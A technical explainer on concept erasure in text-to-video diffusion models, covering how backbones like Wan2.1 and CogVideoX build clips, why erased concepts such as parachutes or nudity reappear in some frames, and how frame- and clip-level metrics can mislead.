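# Concept Erasure in Text-to-Video Generators and Temporal Leakage

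## How text-to-video models build a clip and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure changes a trained image or video generator, or the procedure that samples from it, so that it stops depicting one chosen thing but still produces everything else. This target concept may be an object, a person, a painter's style, an act or a kind of explicit content. Researchers first developed the technique for image generators and have since adapted it to text-to-video models, which turn a text prompt into a clip of a few seconds. Most of the video work uses models with public weights, such as CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, Open-Sora and Wan. The pretrained model that an erasure method starts from is called its backbone.

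Temporal leakage is the presence of an erased concept in some frames of a clip when it is absent from others. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a model whose weights had been edited to remove parachutes, using an earlier method called the low-rank refusal vector. When the model was given a parachute prompt, most frames of the clip had no parachute, but it reappeared in a few frames in the middle. Li and colleagues picked this clip to motivate their own method, but if anything it makes the earlier edit look more effective than it was. Over all their parachute prompts, an image classifier still gave the edited model an average parachute score of 78.6 out of 100, compared with 98.3 before the edit.

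### From a prompt to a clip

A pretrained language network called the text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The Wan models use the multilingual encoder umT5, which supplies 512 vectors, according to their technical report, *Wan* (2025). *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes a model that instead uses a multimodal large language model plus one summary vector from the image-text model CLIP.

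The model works on a compressed grid of numbers instead of pixels. A separate network, the variational autoencoder, encodes video into this grid and decodes the grid back into video. In Wan, the encoder turns each 8×8 patch of pixels into one position with 16 numbers, and four successive frames into one time step, or latent frame. It compresses the first frame only in space, so an 81-frame clip becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames and a 17-frame clip becomes 5. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo compress by the same factors.

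So latent frame 1 holds only visible frame 1, latent frame 2 holds visible frames 2 to 5, and latent frame 21 holds visible frames 78 to 81. A parachute confined to latent frame 11 would appear in visible frames 38 to 41, or a quarter of a second at CogVideoX's rate of 16 frames per second. It might also appear in slightly later frames, because Wan's decoder reuses features from each group of frames when it decodes the next. An erasure method that acts on the compressed clip cannot treat visible frames 38 and 39 differently, because they share a latent frame.

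Generation starts from random noise in the shape of the compressed clip, and a large network called the denoiser removes the noise in many small steps. Li and colleagues use 50 steps for Wan2.1. Each step processes all 21 latent frames together, rather than one after another. The early steps settle the structure of the scene, and the late ones refine texture.

What the denoiser predicts at each step is a velocity, the direction in which the current noisy values should move. Wan's training procedure, flow matching, draws a straight line between noise and a real clip:

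noisy value at time t = t × clean + (1 − t) × noise

velocity = clean − noise

Training minimises the squared error between the predicted velocity and the true one. For example, if a number in the grid has a noise value of −0.6 and a clean value of 0.9, its true velocity is 1.5. At t = 0.4 its noisy value is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and a step to t = 0.5 adds 0.1 × 1.5, which gives 0.15. At sampling time there is no clean value, so each step uses the predicted velocity instead.

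CogVideoX uses an older noise schedule, but its target is also a weighted difference of noise and clean signal, which *Motion Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) treats as "likewise a velocity-type quantity". The sign convention varies between papers. *Wan* points the velocity from noise towards the clean clip, while *T2VUnlearning* (2025), an erasure paper, writes HunyuanVideo's target as noise minus clean signal. This difference is harmless for erasure because if every prediction changes sign, so does every sum and difference of predictions.

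### How frames share information

The denoiser is a stack of blocks. The central operation in most blocks is attention, which lets each token (a small patch of the compressed clip) gather information from other tokens. Video models differ in which tokens each token can attend to.

Early systems added temporal layers to an image model, usually a convolutional network called a U-Net. Spatial attention connects tokens within one frame, and a separate temporal layer connects tokens at the same position in different frames. *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this design with a moving head. If the head shifts between two frames, its tokens in the two frames have no direct link, so the information has to travel through background patches.

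Newer backbones are video diffusion transformers, which treat the whole clip as one sequence of space-time tokens and let every token attend to every other. At 832×480 pixels, Wan's 81-frame clip makes 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 tokens. Full attention over them involves about 1.07 billion pairs. Divided attention, which handles space and time separately, would involve about 52 million, roughly a twentieth as many. Developers accept the extra computation for better results, and *HunyuanVideo* gives superior performance over divided attention as its first reason for using full attention. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) records the same switch to full attention in Open-Sora-Plan, an open-source project separate from Open-Sora.

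The switch matters for erasure because it removes an obvious place to intervene. In the older design, frames exchange information in identifiable layers. In a video diffusion transformer, the same attention that generates each frame also carries information between frames, and only the position code attached to each token marks which frame it belongs to. HunyuanVideo assigns 16 of the 128 channels in each attention head to time and 56 each to height and width. Below, "temporal attention" means any attention that passes information between tokens of different frames, in either design. It runs in both directions, so in the denoiser latent frame 3 can use information from latent frame 20, even though the autoencoder is causal and later frames cannot affect earlier ones during compression.

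### How the text reaches the video

Attention uses learned matrices, called projections, to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and adds in their values in proportion to how well they match. Backbones differ in whether text and video tokens share the same projections.

In cross-attention, video tokens supply the queries and the prompt supplies the keys and values. Each Wan2.1 block runs attention among the video tokens, then cross-attention to the text, then a feed-forward layer that only video tokens enter. Joint attention puts text and video tokens into one sequence. CogVideoX uses joint attention and processes both kinds of token with the same projections and feed-forward layers, with only the normalisation layers specific to each. Dual-stream blocks also attend jointly, but they keep separate projections and feed-forward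 layers for text and video.

The first HunyuanVideo combines the last two designs, following the image model Flux. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes this pattern as a run of dual-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks that apply one set of weights to the combined sequence. HunyuanVideo's successor, HunyuanVideo-1.5, has only dual-stream blocks.

| Backbone | Route of the text | Weights that handle text alone |
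|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | Cross-attention in every block | Key and value projections |
| CogVideoX | Joint attention, shared weights | Normalisation layers only |
| HunyuanVideo (2024) | 20 dual-stream blocks, then 40 single-stream | Text stream of the first 20 blocks |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 54 dual-stream blocks | Text stream of every block |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Dual-stream blocks | Text stream, with its own feed-forward layers |

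The property in the right-hand column determines how precisely a concept can be edited out. Changing how Wan2.1 processes the word "parachute" means changing projections applied only to text, while the corresponding edit in CogVideoX changes projections that are also applied to every video token.

Removing a concept's link to the text has limits, because self-attention, the attention among image tokens, can help produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car pictures from the image model Stable Diffusion, one made from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention contributed in both pictures.

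### Guidance, and guidance in reverse

A denoiser that merely follows its prompt tends to follow it loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerating the difference. As *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) sets out, a single network can give both predictions if a null token stands in for the missing condition. With v(empty) for the prediction without a prompt and w for the guidance weight,

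guided v = v(empty) + w × (v(prompt) − v(empty))

Suppose one number in the grid has v(empty) = 1.0 and, with the target concept as the prompt, v(concept) = 1.4. Li and colleagues use a weight of 5 for Wan2.1, which gives a guided value of 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0.

Gandikota and colleagues turned the same difference round to build ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, the 2023 image method from which much of the video work descends. They begin with the distribution that the edited model ought to have, where P is the original model's distribution, c the concept and η (eta) a strength:

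P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

An image x loses probability the more readily the original model would describe it as c. Bayes' rule rewrites P(c | x) in terms of P(x | c) and P(x), and the gradient of the logarithm then contains only quantities that the model can already estimate, its predictions with and without the concept. Written with velocities, the result is the negative-guidance target:

target = v(empty) − η × (v(concept) − v(empty))

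With the numbers above and η = 2, the target is 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The concept's name used to raise the prediction from 1.0 to 1.4, and in the edited model the name should lower it to 0.2 instead.

Training needs two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student. The student partly denoises an image for the concept prompt. The teacher then makes its two predictions on that image, the formula combines them into a target, and an optimiser adjusts the student until its own prediction for the concept prompt matches the target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such updates. They collect no images because the targets come from the model's own knowledge of the concept. This is very convenient for video, where it is hard to say what the "parachute-free" version of a parachute clip should look like.

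ESD derives its training target for models that predict noise, but the same formula also holds for models that predict velocity. For a given noisy input, the velocity is a fixed multiple of the noise prediction plus a term that depends only on the input. The target weights its two predictions by 1 + η and −η, which add up to one, so the extra term stays the same. *T2VUnlearning* extends the derivation to video, and *FADE* trains on the same target with η = 1.

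Sampling from the edited model still uses ordinary guidance. If the student now predicts 0.2 for the concept and still predicts 1.0 for the empty prompt, a guidance weight of 5 gives 1.0 + 5 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −3.0, where the original model gave 3.0. Guidance magnifies the erasure, which helps remove the concept but may push the picture far from natural. It also magnifies any of the concept that remains. If training lowered the prediction for a latent frame only to 1.1, guidance raises it to 1.5, which is still on the concept's side of the empty-prompt prediction.

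### Adapters

ESD updates the model's own weights. Several of the video methods train an adapter instead, usually of the kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and D, whose product is added to it:

output = W × input + B × (D × input)

The rank r is the width of the bottleneck between D and B. One feed-forward matrix in HunyuanVideo maps 3,072 numbers to 12,288, so it has about 37.7 million entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has 4 × (3,072 + 12,288) = 61,440 entries, about 1/600 as many. In *FADE*, the adapters for one concept take up 1.15 MB, compared with 2.6 GB for the backbone.

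An adapter is a small file that takes little compute to train and is easy to combine with others, but users can also easily leave it off. It therefore protects a publicly released model only if the developer first adds the product B × D to W and publishes the merged weights.

### Removal and preservation

An erasure method aims to stop the model from depicting the target concept (removal) while leaving its other output unchanged (preservation), including the rest of the scene when a prompt names the target. For models that must forget several concepts, Li and colleagues also require that a prompt naming two of them together produce neither.

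Either aim is easy to reach without the other. When Li and colleagues trained a single adapter on 16 concepts at once, the average score for the presence of erased objects fell to 1.8 out of 100, compared with 4.9 for their full method. But the adapter removed the concepts by badly damaging the generator. The model's Fréchet video distance, which measures how far its clips stray from real footage, rose to 729.1, compared with 147.3 for the unedited model and 158.8 for the full method.

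In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use one loss for removing a concept and another for preserving other content. At each training update, they look for the change that most improves removal while letting the preservation loss rise by no more than a set tolerance. If the two gradients conflict by more than the tolerance allows, the method adjusts the removal step until it satisfies the limit. With a tolerance of zero, training can stall, which suggests that removing a concept usually does some damage to other content.

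Filtering finished clips is not enough for a model with public weights, because the generator can still make the concept and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the filter. Gandikota and colleagues make this point about the first Stable Diffusion, which was released with a similar filter and the code needed to disable it.

Retraining on cleaned data is the other obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered image collection took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of the model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Erasure was meant to need less compute and to stay in the weights when the model is shared. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that nobody could circumvent their method even with access to the weights. Later tests on video models do not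 support such a strong claim for erasure in general. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested three kinds of erasure on three video backbones, and in every case the erased model kept some measurable ability to produce the concept, even with its weights frozen.

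## How an erased concept comes back within a clip

Temporal leakage occurs when an erasure method removes a concept from some frames of a clip but misses others. A model that still shows a parachute in every frame after erasure is not an example of leakage, because the method has not worked at all.

Papers use different names for this effect, and their definitions differ on whether the order of frames matters. Li and colleagues call it frame reactivation and look for clips in which a few frames, anywhere in the clip, show the concept much more strongly than the clip does on average. Fan and colleagues call it concept drift and count only clips in which the first tenth is clean and the concept appears later. Xie and colleagues call it temporal re-emergence, meaning that the concept is suppressed early in the clip and resurfaces later. A clip that shows a parachute only in its opening frames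 fits only the first definition.

### When the prompt asks for a late appearance

Some prompts introduce the target partway through the clip. Given "a quiet street, then a garbage truck turns the corner", even the unedited model would leave the truck out of the opening frames. If the edited model shows the truck from frame 40 onwards, the erasure has failed, but the truck has not come back, because the method never removed it from the earlier frames.

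Telling the two cases apart requires running the unedited model on the same prompt from the same starting noise. For example, the erased clip might show the truck only in frames 40 to 49 of 81. If the unedited clip shows the truck throughout, the method removed it from 71 frames and missed ten, which is leakage. If the unedited clip also shows it only in frames 40 to 49, the method removed nothing.

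In the test sets, the target is often missing from the first frame even without erasure. Fan and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the target was visible in the first frame of the unedited Open-Sora clip, and it was absent for 32% of the nudity prompts and 22% of the object prompts. One of their example prompts describes a woman undressing, so a model that follows it starts with a clothed figure. Their drift rate is calculated only from the erased clip, so it counts these cases along with real returns, although they also report the two groups separately.

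### Patterns over time

Xie and colleagues define three patterns on the reactivation curve, which plots the average frame score at each position in the clip:

- Delayed onset: the concept is absent at first and appears after some frame.
- Mid-sequence resurgence: the score is low at both ends and peaks in the middle.
- Progressive accumulation: the score climbs steadily from frame to frame.

An erased concept can also flicker, appearing and disappearing between neighbouring frames. *CleanVideo* (2026), a paper on an erasure method, lists flickering among the failures that occur only in video, and Li and colleagues report that it often accompanies a concept's return partway through a clip.

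Xie and colleagues set no threshold for how long the clean opening must last or how high a peak must be, so anyone matching a curve to a pattern has to judge by eye. Averaging over clips can also create a pattern that no single clip has. Suppose the concept appears at frame 5 in one clip and stays, appears at frame 10 in the next, and so on up to frame 50 in the tenth. Every clip shows delayed onset, but the average climbs in even steps and looks like progressive accumulation. Flicker can vanish too, because clips that flicker at different moments average out to a flat line.

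### What the reactivation curves show

Xie and colleagues made the most detailed temporal measurements, but they tested fairly short clips. On CogVideoX-2B they used 49 frames for nudity and 17 for objects and celebrities. On CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.2-5B they used 25 frames for all three categories.

Xie and colleagues compared three erasure methods. Negative prompting adds the unwanted words as negative conditioning during sampling. SAFREE, also applied during sampling, reduces the weight of concept-related features in the model's attention to the text. T2VUnlearning fine-tunes the model's weights. They plotted each erased model's curve under ordinary prompts and again after a recovery test, in which they optimised a replacement for the concept's word vector to bring the concept back.

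The parachute curves are the most uneven. Under negative prompting and SAFREE, the score jumps from frame to frame even with ordinary prompts. After the recovery test, both curves rise, with peaks at frames such as 3, 9 and 11. Xie and colleagues interpret this as delayed onset and mid-sequence resurgence, though a peak at frame 3 of 17 is too early to count as delayed. Under T2VUnlearning, the curve stays flat and near zero before and after the recovery test, but an image classifier's top prediction was still "parachute" in 8.8% of frames before the test and 16.8% after it.

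The spikes are weaker evidence of leakage at particular moments than they appear. For objects, a frame's score is the classifier's confidence if the target is its first guess and zero otherwise, so a tiny visual change can switch the score on or off. The number of clips also seems small, since nearly all the published object accuracies are multiples of 1/340, which fits 20 clips of 17 frames per class. If the curve uses the same 20 clips, a single frame that switches from zero to a confidence of 0.6 raises the average at that position by 0.03, which is large compared with the mean score of 0.08 under negative prompting.

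Peaks at frames 9 and 11 imply a dip at frame 10. Compression puts frames 10 and 11 in the same latent frame, so the difference between them more likely comes from the video decoder or the classifier's cut-off than from the erasure.

For nudity, by contrast, the score under negative prompting and SAFREE drifts upwards only slightly over the 49 frames, even with ordinary prompts. Under negative prompting, the mean score is 0.257 and the variance is about 0.0001. If the rise is linear, that variance implies an increase of √(12 × 0.0001), or about 0.035, over the clip, for example from 0.24 to 0.27. Xie and colleagues take the low variance as a sign of continuous leakage rather than isolated bad frames. The rise may not come from the erasure, since the unedited model's score should also rise if some of the prompts describe undressing.

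The curves are flat for Barack Obama and Donald Trump, the two celebrities tested. Xie and colleagues suggest that a face occupies a small region, and that once erasure disrupts it, clothing and background hold too little information to rebuild the identity. But they erased the celebrities only with T2VUnlearning, which also produced a flat curve for parachutes, so the method may explain the flat curves better than anything specific to faces.

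The table gives some of their results on CogVideoX-2B with ordinary prompts. The last column is the square root of the variance divided by the mean.

| Target | Erasure | Frames | Mean score | Variance | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | SAFREE | 17 | 0.051 | 0.0007 | About 50% |
| Nudity | Negative prompting | 49 | 0.257 | 0.0001 | About 4% |
| Nudity | T2VUnlearning | 49 | 0.121 | 0.0001 | About 8% |
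| Two celebrities | T2VUnlearning | 17 | 0.265 | 0.0004 | About 8% |

Xie and colleagues claim in their abstract that suppressed concepts "progressively resurface across frames" in a way that frame-level metrics cannot detect. These curves partly support the claim. Only the nudity curves under the two sampling-time methods rise progressively, and for negative prompting the rise is about a seventh of the mean score. The curves for the celebrities and for parachutes under T2VUnlearning are flat, and the other parachute scores fluctuate.

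The second half of the claim fits the nudity results poorly. If every frame scores close to 0.26, the clip mean describes the leakage well. A mean does hide spikes like those in the parachute curves, but those measurements are less reliable. Averaging over frames loses the information, since the reactivation curve is itself built from frame-level scores.

### The same suppression in every frame

The best-tested explanation for leakage is that most erasure methods apply the same suppression to every frame, although the concept's strength varies along the clip. For example, a parachute may open, swing towards the camera and drift away. Suppose the target's name, compared with an empty prompt, raises one predicted value by 0.2 in one latent frame and 0.6 in another. An edit that lowers both by 0.4 leaves −0.2 and +0.2. With a guidance weight of 5, these become −1.0 and +1.0, so sampling pushes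 the concept out of the first latent frame and into the second.

Real edits are less crude, because a changed weight matrix acts on each token's own values and so its effect already differs between frames. The explanation therefore holds only if no single change to the weights can fit all the frames well enough.

Li and colleagues tested it on Wan2.1. Their adapter has a small gate that varies the adapter's strength with the latent frame and the denoising step. When they removed the gate, the mean score for erased objects fell from 4.9 to 4.2 out of 100, which alone would be an improvement. But the reactivation gap, which is the peak frame's score minus the clip mean, rose from 2.7 to 8.5, so the average peak score rose from 7.6 to 12.7.

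This controlled comparison shows that adjusting the suppression within a clip can reduce leakage. It does not establish that the frame index is responsible, because removing the gate also removed the dependence on the denoising step. Li and colleagues trained versions of the gate that used only one of the two inputs and found that both left more of the concept on average (7.5 with the frame index alone and 6.1 with the denoising step alone), but they did not publish the reactivation gap for either version.

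They also report the gap only for variants of their own method. Their evidence that earlier methods leak mid-clip is two example clips, the parachute clip described earlier and one in which an English springer spaniel returns after erasure by *VideoEraser* (2025), which works during sampling and needs no training. *CleanVideo* makes a similar diagnosis, that earlier methods have no mechanism for choosing where and when to intervene. Its own intervention depends on the current state of the clip, the denoising step and the prompt.

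### Motion phrasing

Li and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to how the text is encoded. Some methods edit the weights directly so that the vector for "parachute" produces the output of a harmless substitute. But the text encoder's output for a word depends on context, so "parachute drifting" gives a different vector from "parachute" alone.

Suppose that the vector for the longer phrase is 0.8 times the direction of the bare word plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it. In the simplest case, an edit that redirects only the bare word gives

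edited output = 0.8 × (output for the substitute) + 0.6 × (original output for the other direction)

If the second direction also evokes a parachute, that part of the concept remains after the edit. These numbers are invented, and Li and colleagues do not report how far real motion phrases lie from the bare word. To address the problem, they edit the average of the bare word's vector and the vectors of four motion phrases, which they generated with GPT-4 and filtered by hand.

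No experiment in the paper tested this remedy on its own. The closest one removed the whole weight-editing stage, which raised the mean score from 4.9 to 17.1 and the reactivation gap from 2.7 to 8.2. The motion phrases could account for anywhere from none to most of that difference.

A mismatch between the prompt and the edited word can explain why some of the concept is left over, but not why it shows up in frame 40 and not in frame 10, because every frame is conditioned on the same prompt. The mismatch could explain this leakage only if the motion phrase mattered more in some frames than in others, which is the previous explanation.

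### Attention between frames

Xie et al. and Fan et al. both attribute leakage to temporal attention. In their account, erasure weakens the concept but leaves a trace in the tokens of some frames. Tokens in other frames attend to those tokens and pick up part of the trace. The smaller Wan2.1 model has 30 blocks and typically samples in 50 steps, so a trace has 1,500 chances to spread.

Both groups describe this as movement from earlier frames to later ones. Fan and colleagues write that a concept erased in the initial frame may reappear in subsequent frames. But most current video models denoise all the frames together, so no frame is finished before the others, and a trace of the concept can spread backwards as easily as forwards. "Re-emergence" describes only what a viewer sees when the clip plays, not the order in which the model made the frames.

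When a model generates a whole clip from text and noise, the first frame has no causal priority in the denoiser, which affects the choice of remedy. Fan and colleagues concentrate part of their erasure training on the first frame because, in their words, it is "causally upstream of the rest of the clip". That would be true if a user supplied the first frame as an image and the model continued from it.

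Indirect evidence supports the idea that attention can carry an object between frames. In *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) took an image model that had not been trained on video and applied its self-attention across frames. They computed queries from one frame and keys from the frame before it, then averaged the attention maps over layers and heads. They multiplied an object's mask in the earlier frame by the averaged map to predict its mask in the next frame, and repeated this step to track the object through the video. With some tuning for each video and a separate segmentation model to sharpen the masks, the system achieved state-of-the-art results among trackers that had no training for the task.

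The attention weights link an object in one frame to the same object in the next, even without training on video. However, Kim and colleagues used real footage in which the object was already in both frames. Leakage would require attention to help create an object in a frame where erasure had removed it, which is a much stronger claim.

The evidence from erased models is also indirect. Xie and colleagues show that attention maps from the network's last layer become diffuse after T2VUnlearning and regain a coherent shape around the object after the recovery test. Attention to the object therefore returns when the object does, but the maps don't establish which causes the other, or that anything passed between frames. Xie and colleagues support the claim that traces propagate by citing a paper on improving motion in video generators, not a study of erasure. Fan and colleagues found much more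 drift in a version of their method that trained only on the first frame, but this version dropped all their clip-wide training losses at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of attention.

Attention between frames may not produce leakage on its own. It helps a model keep frames consistent, so if one frame holds a trace of the concept and twenty are clean, the clean frames might suppress it. If the trace did spread, the scores would probably follow a smooth curve, as they do for nudity, but the parachute score peaks, dips and peaks again within three frames.

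One could test this explanation directly by regenerating a leaking clip with the same erased model and the same noise, blocking attention from the clean frames to the leaking ones, and checking whether the concept still appears in the same places. Neither the two groups that propose the explanation nor Li and colleagues run this experiment, so for now the role of attention is an inference from how the models are built.

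### Clips generated piece by piece

Some generators make later frames after earlier ones. These autoregressive models finish a short piece of video, store its attention keys and values, and use them to generate the next piece, so no piece attends to later ones. In such a model, an erased concept could actually spread from earlier frames to later ones. If a parachute appears in the third piece despite the erasure, it becomes part of the input for the fourth. Removing the concept from the early pieces might therefore protect the rest of the clip.

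Existing erasure methods may not carry over to these models without changes. Li and colleagues' gate depends on a frame's position as a fraction of the clip's length, but a clip that can be extended indefinitely has no fixed length. The attention patterns also shift. *StreamErase* (2026), which adapts a model that attends in both directions to work piece by piece, needed three stages of further training to correct for this shift. However, it erases content from real-world video rather than removing a concept from a text-to-video generator.

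Li and colleagues leave autoregressive generators, which produce a clip piece by piece, to future work. In their review of earlier methods, Xie and colleagues mention erasure for autoregressive image models but not for autoregressive video models. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of concept erasure on an autoregressive text-to-video model, so it is unknown whether leakage in these models increases as the clip goes on.

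## Measuring erasure frame by frame and clip by clip

To measure erasure in video, researchers use a detector to give each frame a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of the target concept. They combine the frame scores of each clip into one number, then average over many clips. The detector and the method of combining its scores both affect the result, so two papers could report very different numbers for the same clips.

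### Scoring a frame for an object

Most object tests use Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as parachute, church, garbage truck and golf ball. The detector is usually ResNet-50, an image classifier that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability. Papers turn these probabilities into a frame score in at least three ways:

- In *CleanVideo*, a frame scores 1 if the target is among the five most probable classes and 0 otherwise.
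- Xie and colleagues' rule, described earlier, counts the target only if it is the top class.
- Li and colleagues restrict the classifier to the ten Imagenette classes and use its confidence in the target.

Suppose a frame still shows a faint smudge in the sky after erasure. ResNet-50 gives "parachute" a probability of 0.05, three other classes rank higher, and the other nine Imagenette classes share 0.01. The frame scores 1 under the top-five rule and 0 under the top-class rule. If the restricted classifier rescales its ten probabilities to sum to one, "parachute" gets 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83.

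A detector can also miss the concept. In Li and colleagues' tests, the unedited Wan2.1 model scores only 56.6 out of 100 for cassette players, far below its score for parachutes, because the model draws cassette players badly, the classifier fails to recognise them, or both. A low score after erasure is therefore weaker evidence of erasure for cassette players than for parachutes. Li and colleagues left out the tench, a fish, because Wan2.1 draws it as a duck, so any method would have appeared to erase it perfectly.

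### Scoring a frame for nudity

Most papers detect nudity with NudeNet, which labels the body parts it finds and gives each a confidence score. Researchers must decide which labels count as nudity and set a confidence threshold. *CleanVideo* counts a frame as nude if NudeNet reports exposed female breasts, male genitals, female genitals or an anus with a confidence above 0.6. It leaves out NudeNet's label for exposed buttocks, so a naked person filmed from behind could be counted as clean.

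These choices may explain some surprising figures. Li and colleagues generated clips from the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet flagged 84% of the frames from the unedited Wan2.1. Gandikota and colleagues' count for Stable Diffusion 1.4, on a benchmark of the same size, is equivalent to about 17% of images. Wan2.1 may well generate more nudity than an older image model, but a fivefold difference suggests that the two tests also counted different things.

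*Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) uses one classifier for nudity, objects and styles. The classifier assigns a single label to each frame, and the frame counts as a hit if that label is the target. Detecting nudity this way doesn't require a list of body parts, but a frame showing a church in the style of Van Gogh can count as a church or as a Van Gogh, but not both.

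### Scoring a frame for a person or a style

To measure whether a person has been erased, evaluators use a face-recognition network that turns each detected face into a vector. Photographs of the same person give similar vectors. The frame score is the cosine similarity between the vector for the face in the frame and the vectors for reference photographs. Frames without a visible face have no score. When a celebrity faces the camera for ten frames with a similarity of 0.8 and turns away for the other ten, the clip mean is 0.8 if the evaluator skips the frames without a score and 0.4 if the evaluator counts them as zero.

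A test can instead report how often a classifier recognises the person. When Li and colleagues erased 30 celebrities at once, the recognition rate for those celebrities was 6.4%. The rate for ten celebrities they meant to keep was 86.1%, compared with 90.8% in the unedited model.

To measure style erasure, Li and colleagues use CLIP to compare each frame with held-out works by the artist. The average similarity across five painters fell from 90.6 to 35.4 out of 100. A frame in no particular style would probably not score zero against a Monet, so 35.4 might be a substantial remnant of the style or close to the lowest possible score. Scoring ordinary footage against the same paintings would show which.

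The style test in *CleanVideo* asks OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one of five painters, with no option for "none of these". If its choices for clips without a recognisable style spread evenly, complete erasure would score about 20%. The method's average is close to that on HunyuanVideo (23.0%) but not on CogVideoX-2B (36.4%). The paper reports these figures as percentages of frames, but the prompt shows GPT-4o several frames and asks for a single answer. One answer per clip cannot reveal a style that returns for only a few frames.

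### From frame scores to a clip

Let s[f] be the score of frame f in a clip of F frames, and call the frame a hit if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The main measures are:

frame-averaged rate = hits in all clips / frames in all clips

clip mean = (s[1] + s[2] + … + s[F]) / F

peak frame = the largest of s[1], …, s[F]

reactivation gap = peak frame − clip mean

any-frame leakage = clips with at least one hit / all clips

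concept drift rate = clips with a clean opening and a later hit / clips with a clean opening

reactivation curve at frame f = average of s[f] over all clips

Li and colleagues define the reactivation gap and report the frame-averaged nudity rate, which is the share of frames flagged for nudity. The drift rate comes from Fan and colleagues, who treat the first 10% of frames as the opening. Any-frame leakage comes from *CleanVideo*, whose separate "Nudity Rate" also counts a clip if any of its frames is flagged. If 10 of 100 clips each have one nude frame out of 17, the Nudity Rate is 10%, while the frame-averaged rate is 0.6%.

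### Three clips, seven measures

In this example, three clips have 20 frames each, and a frame counts as a hit if its score is above 0.5. In the brief clip, the concept is fully present in frames 10 and 11 and absent elsewhere. The faint clip scores 0.1 in every frame. The full clip scores 1 in every frame, as it would without erasure.

| Measure | Brief clip | Faint clip | Full clip | All three |
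|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Peak frame | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Reactivation gap | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Frames with a hit | 10% | 0% | 100% | 37% |
| Any-frame leakage | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Concept drift | Yes | No | Not counted | 50% |

A clip with two frames of unmistakable nudity has the same mean score as a clip in which the detector is slightly unsure about 20 frames. The peak frame score separates these two clips, but it can't distinguish the clip with brief nudity from one that shows nudity throughout. The gap singles out the clip with brief nudity, but it is zero, the best possible score, for the clip with nudity throughout, where erasure failed completely. The drift rate also excludes that clip, because its first two frames already show the concept.

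The reactivation curve for the three clips is 0.37 in most frames and jumps to 0.70 at frames 10 and 11. A single clip causes the whole jump, so the curve does not show a general tendency for the concept to resurface mid-clip.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 makes every frame of the faint clip a hit, which raises any-frame leakage from 67% to 100%. The drift rate also rises, from 50% to 100%, because the faint clip no longer has a clean opening and only the brief clip remains in the denominator.

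### How averages hide short returns

Suppose one method leaves the concept in every frame of two clips out of 100 and in no frames of the others. A second method leaves it in a single latent frame, or four visible frames, of 30 clips out of 100. If each clip has 81 frames, the second method has the lower frame-averaged rate, about 1.5% compared with 2%, but the higher any-frame leakage, 30% compared with 2%.

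Any-frame leakage counts a whole clip as leaking if the concept is detected in one frame, so it can't be lower than the frame-averaged rate for the same clips and detection threshold. The results in *CleanVideo* break this rule. On CogVideoX-2B, the paper's method leaves the erased style in 36.4% of frames, but any-frame leakage is only 6%. For the unedited model, the target object appears in 83.8% of frames, but any-frame leakage is 73%. The two metrics must come from different clips or different detector settings, so readers can't combine them to work out how briefly the erased concept reappears.

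### How any-frame leakage exaggerates

Any-frame leakage has the opposite weakness, because a single mistake by the detector condemns the whole clip. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean frames and its errors are independent, the share of clean clips that it flags is

1 − 0.99^F

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one frame in a clip is 16% for 17 frames, 39% for 49 frames and 56% for 81 frames. A method that erased the concept perfectly would then appear to leak in more than half of its 81-frame clips.

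Detector errors in neighbouring frames are correlated because the frames look alike. If all frames decoded from the same latent frame shared the same errors, an 81-frame clip would have 21 independent chances of a false positive instead of 81, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate per frame would flag about 19% of clean clips. The true figure depends on the detector and the footage, so the best way to find it is to run the detector on clips known to lack the concept. The result should be published next to the leakage rate. For nudity, these should be clips of clothed people, because empty landscapes would make the detector look too reliable.

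This control matters most when differences between methods are small. *CleanVideo* reports 8% any-frame leakage for objects on HunyuanVideo, using 17-frame test clips. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean frame in 200 would produce the same 8% with no leakage.

The concept also has more chances to reappear in longer clips. If each latent frame had a 2% chance of showing it, independently of the others, about 10% of 17-frame clips and 35% of 81-frame clips would leak. A leakage rate measured on short clips is therefore a poor guide to leakage in a model that people will use for longer ones.

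### What the gap and the drift rate leave out

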